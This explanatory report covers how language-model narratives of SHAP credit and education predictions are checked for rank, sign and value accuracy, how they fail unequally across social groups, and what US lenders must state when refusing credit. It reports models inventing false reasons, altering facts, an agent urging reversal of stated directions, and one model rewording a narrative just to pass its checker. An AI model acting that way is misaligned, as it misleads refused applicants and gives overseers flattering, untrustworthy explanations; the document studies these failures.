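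Suppose a language model wrote this about the refused loan applicant, using the four features with the largest scores:

> We refused your application mainly because your current account is in debit. Your savings of less than 500 were the next most important factor, followed by your lack of known assets. Your free housing also counted against you.

| Feature | Score | Rank in text (correct rank) | Direction in text | Value in text |
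|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current account | −0.409 | 1 (1) | against | in debit |
| Assets | −0.164 | **3 (2)** | against | none known |
| Savings account | −0.152 | **2 (3)** | against | **less than 500** |
| Housing | +0.089 | 4 (4) | **against** | free |

The entries in bold are wrong. Swapping two features produces two rank errors, so rank accuracy is 50%. Sign and value accuracy are each 75%. Rank accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are, so swapping assets and savings, which have almost equal scores, lowers it as much as swapping debit and housing.

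A text can also pass all three checks with absurd strength labels:

> The most important factor was your current account, which is in debit and counted slightly against you. Next came your lack of known assets and then your savings of less than 100, which both counted against you. The fourth factor, your free housing, was decisive in your favour.

Every rank, direction and value in the text is correct, but it describes 40% of the total influence as slight and 9% as decisive, and the applicant was refused anyway.

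Words about a feature's strength affect the result of the check only if they change the rank that the checking model extracts. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) gives an example about a student's exam. The narrative mentioned four features in the right order but introduced the last with "most critically", so the checking model ranked it second. If the narrative had also called it the fourth factor, the error might have gone unnoticed.

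Designers could add a fourth check by giving the writing model a fixed list of strength labels. Code would then compare each label in the text with the one the designers' cut-offs produce. With DataRobot's cut-offs, the debit should be labelled strong and the housing medium, so both labels in the text above would fail. The writing model would have to repeat the same few words, whereas Cedro and Martens treat a varied vocabulary as a mark of a good narrative.

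### Sending the errors back to the writer

He and Martens used the three checks to correct narratives automatically. They started with 100 narratives about predictions from five datasets, including German credit data. One copy of a language model extracted the ranks, signs and values, and code compared them with the scores. Another copy then received a list of errors and revised the text. The list named the feature and the type of error but did not give the correct answer.

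These are the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| | Original text | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank accuracy | 90.5% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| Sign accuracy | 95.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Value accuracy | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Narratives with an error | 30 | 6 | 3 |

An older DeepSeek model wrote four sets of narratives, and He and Martens chose the worst set as the originals to leave room for improvement. The table therefore shows how well the system repairs errors, not how often a good model makes them.

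Claude Sonnet 4.5 could work out the corrections from vague feedback because its instructions still included the scores. Some other models needed more specific feedback. Mistral Medium 3.1 left 21 faulty narratives after vague feedback, but only 8 when the feedback included the correct rank, sign or value. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the number fell from 14 to 5.

He and Martens used the same kind of check to guide the revisions and to measure their success, so the final figures may be too favourable. They reread the narratives that the check had rejected but not those it had passed, relying on an earlier validation in which the checking model had missed no errors.

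Some of the rejected narratives were correct. The checking models had trouble ranking features when a text described their influence with "slightly", "marginally" or "minor", and five different models sometimes disagreed about the same text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got one narrative to pass by adding phrases such as "second most impactful" and "the fourth factor", which made it more like a template.

He and Martens also added an agent that suggested ways to make the prose flow better. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, rank accuracy fell from 90.5% to 86.0%, and 28 narratives still had errors after two revisions. The agent had recommended grouping similar features, which changed their order, and had sometimes recommended reversing the stated direction of a feature's influence to fit common sense.

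This agent did judge strength words, but without the scores. One narrative stated that the father's job was the most influential feature and "slightly boosted" a student's chance of passing. The agent recommended deleting "slightly" because the word seemed to contradict "most influential". But the largest influence on a prediction can still be slight, so the original wording could have been right.

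### When the scores defy common sense

Language models are especially likely to describe a feature's influence backwards when its actual direction seems implausible. In one of He and Martens's cases, a lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the language model described it as a disadvantage.

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (November 2026) examined such errors across social groups. They took 100 people with an unfavourable prediction from each of four datasets. Depending on the dataset, an unfavourable prediction meant being refused credit, a promotion or a place at law school, or having to take remedial classes. Five language models wrote narratives from each person's profile and top three SHAP scores. A sixth extracted the claims, and 94 of 100 extractions checked manually were fully correct.

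| Writing model | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.8% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 80.5% | 95.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 72.5% | 95.5% |

The two small models did about as well as GPT-3.5 did with negative scores on film reviews in Feldhus and colleagues' study. In 86% of sign errors, the model presented a favourable feature as a reason for the bad outcome. In the German credit data, a "critical" credit history counted in some applicants' favour, as did having no current account or no known savings. GPT-4o mini never described these values correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so in 80% to 94% of cases.

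The refused applicant's delayed payments, which oddly counted in favour of giving credit, are a value of this kind. A small language model could easily present them as a reason for refusal. The explanation would look more sensible, and readers would have no reason to question the lender's model or the scores.

Van den Bulck and colleagues identify two mechanisms behind the errors that affected social groups unequally. In one, the language model's general knowledge overrides the scores. Having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour in the promotion data, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. About half of the women had this much experience, compared with a quarter of the men. As a result, GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for 70% of men but 37% of women.

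Accuracy showed a similar gap between older employees (67%) and younger ones (34%). When the researchers relabelled the younger employees as older and changed nothing else, accuracy barely moved, from 34% to 32%. The model was therefore reacting to the employees' experience and not to their stated age.

The other mechanism is that the language model invents a reason when the scores don't provide one. For a third of the students assigned to remedial classes, all three top features pointed towards passing. They were still assigned because the threshold was only a 10% predicted risk of failing. Two of the language models presented favourable features as risks, and told students who had never failed a class, "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". Students in poor health were in this position more often than other students (44% compared with 25%), so they received more of these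 false reasons. A template would have accurately listed the three favourable features, though this might have puzzled the student.

GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts as well. For employees who had received outside job offers, it wrote that they had few offers and that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 made too few errors to show any of these group differences in accuracy. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6's instructions disclosed the race of law school applicants, it told 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants that characteristics such as race had played no part in the decision. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced the 38% to 10%.

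These disclaimers are true, but the narratives had a limit of 250 words. When the instructions disclosed race, narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three, compared with 28.0% when race was withheld. Withholding race, sex, age and health removed most differences of this kind but not the sign errors, which came from other features. With these attributes withheld, only the two most accurate models showed no significant difference between groups. This could be a problem for lenders that prefer to run a small model on their own computers to keep applicants' data private.

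### Preferred text and useful text

Pourghasem asked 12 people to compare template text about the phone-sensor data with text written by the language model Llama 3. Three of them were familiar with explanation methods and nine were not. Each person judged 12 cases, and they preferred the language model's text in 77.8% of all responses. The nine who were unfamiliar with explanation methods chose the template in only 11% of their responses.

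These nine people also rated the language model's text as more faithful, although the template copied its claims from the scores. The template gave the direction of every influence it listed, while the language model's text often put little emphasis on direction. Pourghasem suggests that people judged the template as less faithful because it was less clear. The three experts rated the two texts about equally faithful. The very low p-values in the thesis overstate the certainty, because the analysis treats 108 responses from nine people as independent. Even so, reader ratings are a poor substitute for checking a text against the scores.

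A preferred text may not help anyone make a better decision either. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness* (May 2026), using a model that forecast a household's weekly electricity use. For each of 60 weeks, they had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write a narrative about the forecast. The same two language models, rather than people, acted as the readers and made 2,730 judgments. They always saw the input data and the SHAP scores, with or without a narrative.

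| Reader's task | Correct without narratives | Correct with narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict the effect of changing three features | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge the size of the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | **15.0%** |

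Only the last difference was statistically significant. For this task, the researchers made the consumption figures for earlier weeks too low in winter and too high in summer, then reran the forecasting model and SHAP. The narratives described the new scores without warning that the data looked wrong.

Readers with a narrative seem to have become more willing to accept any forecast. They called 1.7% of the normal forecasts and 15% of the corrupted ones unreliable, compared with 5% and 30% without a narrative. Checks of rank, sign and value would not catch this problem, because a narrative can report the scores from corrupted data perfectly.

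In a further experiment, Lukassen and colleagues gave some readers a narrative about the wrong week. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. The researchers conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence, but the evidence is mixed. The increase for the wrong narrative just missed statistical significance. The right narrative raised confidence significantly in this experiment but had no significant effect in the first task.

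The study is also too small to rule out a useful gain on most of the tasks. Language models can easily read a table of SHAP scores, so a narrative that repeats the table gives them little new information. People who struggle with such tables could benefit more, as the comprehension results of Martens and colleagues suggest, or fluent text could reassure them more easily. The study did not include a template in its comparison, so a template's text about corrupted data might be just as reassuring.

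### Letting code decide what the text claims

In a hybrid system, code chooses the claims and a language model only puts them into smoother prose. Pourghasem tested part of this idea on 20 cases from the artificial spike data. In one version, the language model received every score and a cut-off for deciding which mattered. In the other, code applied the cut-offs and passed the model only the influential moments.

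Faithfulness averaged 3.80 on a scale from 1 to 5 when the language model applied the cut-off, and 5.00 when code did. The entire difference came from the ten cases without a spike, where nearly all the scores were close to zero. The language model sometimes wrote that these scores exceeded the cut-off. The ratings were internal, so independent readers might have been stricter, but code is better suited to comparing numbers.

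The text that people preferred in Pourghasem's user study also came from a hybrid of this kind, so prose can be appealing even when its claims are chosen in advance. The language model can still add claims, however. After Pourghasem described the phone's sensors in the instructions, the model began to treat attribution scores as sensor readings. It wrote that "strong upward acceleration" had led the classifier to predict standing, although it had received only a high score for that sensor. An explicit instruction not to infer movements solved the problem in the cases Pourghasem examined.

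A language model that smooths the text can also remove or rearrange what the code has chosen. Hong and Roth found that a fluent rewrite of the top sentence and word helped a reader much less than the plain sentence template. The agent that He and Martens used to improve the prose made the rankings worse. A hybrid therefore needs a check after the rewrite as well as good selection before it.

A stricter design would give the language model complete clauses, such as "your savings of less than 100 counted moderately against you", and let it add only the words between them. Code could then check that every clause appeared word for word and in the right order, and print the plain template if the check failed. This would protect the strength labels along with the ranks, signs and values, and wouldn't need a second language model.

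The language model could still add a false claim between the clauses, for example that low savings suggest poor planning. Designers could prevent this by allowing only a short list of linking phrases. But Biran and McKeown's program already varied its templates and linking phrases in 2017 without a language model, so a hybrid this strict would leave the language model little to do.

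## Do the reasons lenders give for refusing credit reflect the model?

US lenders must give reasons that accurately describe what their model scored, but they can choose how to select those reasons. Two methods that the official rules allow can produce different main reasons for the same refusal. Even an accurate reason may not tell the applicant what would get a loan approved.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must either state its reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The reasons must be "specific" and include the "principal" ones. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of these rules, says in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) that these notices help expose discrimination and help people improve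 their credit or correct a lender's mistakes.

Many lenders produce the notices much as a template program would. A table links each feature in the model to a stock phrase, called a *reason code*, and software prints the phrases for the features that hurt the applicant most. The CFPB provides sample forms with a checklist of common reasons and a space for others. If no phrase on the list describes the factor the model used, the lender can't just tick the closest one.

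### What counts as a principal reason

The CFPB's official commentary on Regulation B, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if it looks irrelevant to the applicant. If the age of a car led to the refusal, the notice must give that as a reason.

Lenders don't have to give a set number of reasons, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The word "principal" is in effect a strength label, but the commentary sets no cut-off for it. It also has no rule about the order of the reasons, so an applicant can't assume the first one mattered most.

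A notice can contain much less than the template texts in earlier sections. Lenders don't have to give percentages or say what counted in the applicant's favour. They also don't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can leave out the direction of an influence. Under the commentary, for example, a lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

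Lenders must sometimes give reasons that come from outside the model. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the employee's review. If the score alone doesn't decide the application and an employee then refuses it, the reasons must come from both stages. Some lenders also refuse anyone with a particular problem, such as a bankruptcy, and must then name that problem. A program that always took its reasons from SHAP values would get some of these cases wrong, even if the values were accurate.

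Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that uses a credit score from a credit report in refusing someone must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. The lender normally lists at most four factors, in order of importance, but can list a fifth if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the credit score, which may be only one part of the lender's decision, so they do not replace the reasons that Regulation B requires.

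### Two permitted comparisons

The commentary describes two ways to select reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. Both find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. The average can come from all applicants, or from those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. If $p_i$ is the applicant's points for factor $i$ and $\bar{p}_i$ is the group's average, the program ranks the factors by

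$$\text{shortfall}_i = \bar{p}_i - p_i$$

In this invented example, a lender awards points for credit use (the share of available credit someone has borrowed), credit history and recent inquiries. More points are better.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, near the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 30 | 45 | 15 | 42 | **12** |
| Credit history | 20 | 40 | **20** | 28 | 8 |
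| Inquiries | 15 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 65 | 105 | 40 | 90 | 25 |

The main reason for the refusal is credit history when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but credit use when the comparison is with people who only just passed. Those people also had fairly weak histories, averaging 28 points, so history explains less of why they got credit and this applicant did not.

A lender whose model uses only three factors could avoid the problem by listing them all. If the model uses 30 factors and the notice has room for four reasons, the choice of comparison group can determine which factors the applicant is told about. The near-pass group is the more natural choice for someone who wants to know why they missed the pass mark, while comparison with all applicants may be more useful to someone who wants to know how their finances look in general. If the notice doesn't name the comparison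 group, the reader has to guess which one the lender used.

Lenders may use any other method that gives results "substantially similar" to either of these. SHAP clearly qualifies for a model that adds up points for independent factors, because each SHAP score is then the shortfall with its sign reversed. It matches one permitted method if the baseline is all applicants, and the other if the baseline is applicants near the pass mark.

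SHAP is harder to judge on a neural network or a large collection of decision trees. These models don't assign separate points to each factor, so there are no shortfalls to compare with the SHAP scores. SHAP is a reasonable extension of the permitted methods, but the commentary doesn't settle whether SHAP's results are similar enough. It also doesn't explain how to apply the similarity test when the two permitted methods disagree, as they do here.

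### When several features share a phrase

A model may use dozens of features about missed payments, while a lender's list of reasons has only one phrase for them, such as "delinquent credit obligations". The program then has to rank either the features or the phrases.

Suppose an applicant falls short by 12 points on credit use, 6 on late payments in the past year, 5 on the time since the last missed payment and 4 on accounts in collection. Credit use comes first if the program ranks single features, but delinquency comes first, with 15 points, if the program adds up the shortfalls that share a phrase.

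Adding up the features under one heading can also hide a reason. If recent late payments lower someone's score by 10 points compared with the average, but a good older record raises it by 7, the combined shortfall is only 3. Delinquency might then drop off the list of reasons, even though recent late payments lowered the score more than any other feature. MorphoSHAP's sentences about images have the same weakness.

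The shared phrase also makes mistakes in a credit file harder to correct. Someone whose file wrongly shows an account in collection needs to know that this account counted against them. If the reason given is "delinquent credit obligations", they might check their recent payments instead.

Regulation B's commentary on the sample forms limits how broad a stated reason can be. If a lender considers only references from banks and similar institutions, it should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". In its 2023 circular, the CFPB applied the same principle to newer kinds of data. It argued that if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably not be enough either.

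The shopping example has a real precedent. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission sued the credit card company CompuCredit, alleging that it had reduced people's credit limits for using their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. A customer told only that the reason was "purchasing history" would be unlikely to guess that it meant using the card at such places.

More detail isn't always better. Many applicants would struggle to understand a feature such as "balance on accounts opened in the past 24 months divided by their combined limit". Lenders could reduce the problem by building models from features that people understand, as Rossberg and colleagues did with their customer data.

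### A true reason may not lead to approval

Suppose the pass mark in the points example is 88. The applicant has 65 points and needs 23 more. Raising credit history to the average for all applicants would add 20 points, and raising credit use to the average would add 15. Both reasons are true, but an applicant who acted on only one of them in this way would be refused again.

Now suppose the lender gives up to 55 points for credit use. If the applicant paid off every card and earned all 55, the total would be 90, enough to pass. But a notice based on all applicants would still put credit history first, which mostly takes time to improve. To identify paying off the cards as a sufficient change, the program needs the number of points each realistic change would add as well as the shortfalls.

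The problem is worse when features interact. Suppose being unemployed or being overdrawn was enough on its own for a flag. The applicant who was both could receive a notice that correctly lists both problems and still not know that fixing only one would not remove the flag. Lenders don't have to explain this, since the commentary requires them only to list the factors.

A lender could report how its present model would score a changed application, for example that the same application with no card debt would have scored 90. This would give the applicant much more information than "credit use", and a program could check it with one extra run of the model. One defence of the rule is that promising approval would be risky, because the lender's model or pass mark, or other details of the application, may change before the applicant reapplies. But a lender can report a score from the present model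 without promising approval.

### Do explanation tools find the right features?

For a complex model, whether a notice is accurate depends first on whether the lender's software finds the features that led to the refusal. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, tested this with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). They evaluated tools from seven companies alongside open-source methods. Some tools reliably identified features that led to a model's refusals, but no tool did best on every test.

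This is encouraging evidence that lenders can use complex models and still find accurate reasons. It also means lenders can't assume that every tool will find them, which fits the disagreements between methods that Krishna and colleagues found. A notice is wrong if it lists a factor that helped the applicant.

Even with a good tool, the program still has to choose a comparison, combine features and turn them into phrases, and any of these steps can introduce errors. Testing the finished notices would catch more errors than testing the tool alone. For a few hundred refused applicants, a lender could raise the factors named in each notice to the near-pass average and record the change in the score, then do the same with an equal number of factors that the notice left out.

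In the points example, a notice that named credit use and history would pass easily. Raising the points for both would add 20 to the total, while raising the points for inquiries would add 5. The total would still be only 85, too low for approval, so a test that counted only approvals would wrongly treat the notice as a failure.

### What happened to the circulars

Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit, although the CFPB's guidance on algorithms is no longer in force. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that basing credit decisions on complex algorithms does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. The 2023 circular added the warnings about checklists and vague phrases.

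The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it argued that guidance should exist only where it is necessary and makes compliance easier. It also planned to reduce enforcement and saw no strong reason for anyone to have relied on the documents. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but the law firm Morgan Lewis still listed both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026 in its *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*.

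The notice does not specifically criticize either circular. It says that much of the CFPB's guidance went beyond the law, but its examples concern fees for account information and advances on wages. The circulars were never binding. The 2023 circular states that it is a general statement of policy and imposes no legal requirements. Its central points came from the act, Regulation B and the commentary, which the withdrawal does not change.

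On 22 April 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, according to its *Regulations and policy* page. Under this test, a lending practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The page mentions no change to refusal notices, and the current commentary still contains the requirements described above. Another rule, issued on 1 May, removed reasons for denial from the data that lenders must collect and report about small-business loans, so outsiders will have less information to check those reasons against.

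The trade article *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the CFPB issued a newer circular, 2026-03, on 5 May 2026, but this circular probably does not exist. According to the article, lenders that use machine learning remain fully responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons, even if their models are proprietary or impossible to interpret. Liput runs a company that sells risk-management tools to the mortgage industry.

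Searches found no official copy of this circular. In June 2026, the CFPB's page on regulations and policy listed the April and May rules but no circular. Its *Recent updates* page showed no 2026 circular in early December, but this is weak evidence because the page also omits the two rules. The CFPB had also withdrawn the 2022 document that set up its system of circulars. Liput's description closely matches Circular 2022-03, so the article may have the wrong number and date. Lenders should not cite Circular 2026-03 without an official copy, but the duty it supposedly describes applies whether or not the circular exists.

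### What lenders and consumer advocates want

The disagreement is mostly about who should spell out the duty, and how. In *CFPB withdraws interpretive rules, advisory opinions, policy statements, more*, America's Credit Unions, a trade group for lenders, says it generally prefers formal rules to guidance because lenders and others can comment on a proposed rule before it takes effect. But it acknowledges that some of the withdrawn documents had given credit unions clarity and flexibility.

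Other critics objected to the CFPB's attitude to AI and machine learning. *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), an article on the law-firm blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, accused the agency of "overt suspicion" towards them. The accusation has some basis, since the 2023 circular discusses consumer surveillance at length as well as notices. But the circular's basic requirement already applied to simpler scoring systems.

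Consumer advocates stress that withdrawing the circulars leaves lenders' obligations intact. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) warns that companies that ignore the law still risk private lawsuits, and adds that lawyers can still use the circulars' reasoning. It is more worried about the changes to Regulation B. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* reports that the April rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and that the National Fair Housing Alliance is suing to overturn it.

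Both sides give similar practical advice on lenders' templates. Liput recommends that lenders document how they turn a model's output into the reasons on a notice, so that reviewers can check the reasoning independently. The record would need to include the comparison group, the table of phrases and the rule for combining features, because changing any of these can change the reasons even when the model stays the same.

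Federal enforcement has narrowed but continues. According to the CFPB's *Annual Performance Report FY25*, the agency is checking whether financial institutions comply with the rules on refusal notices as part of its work on "debanking", the practice of denying people banking services for reasons such as their politics or religion. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can also enforce the law.
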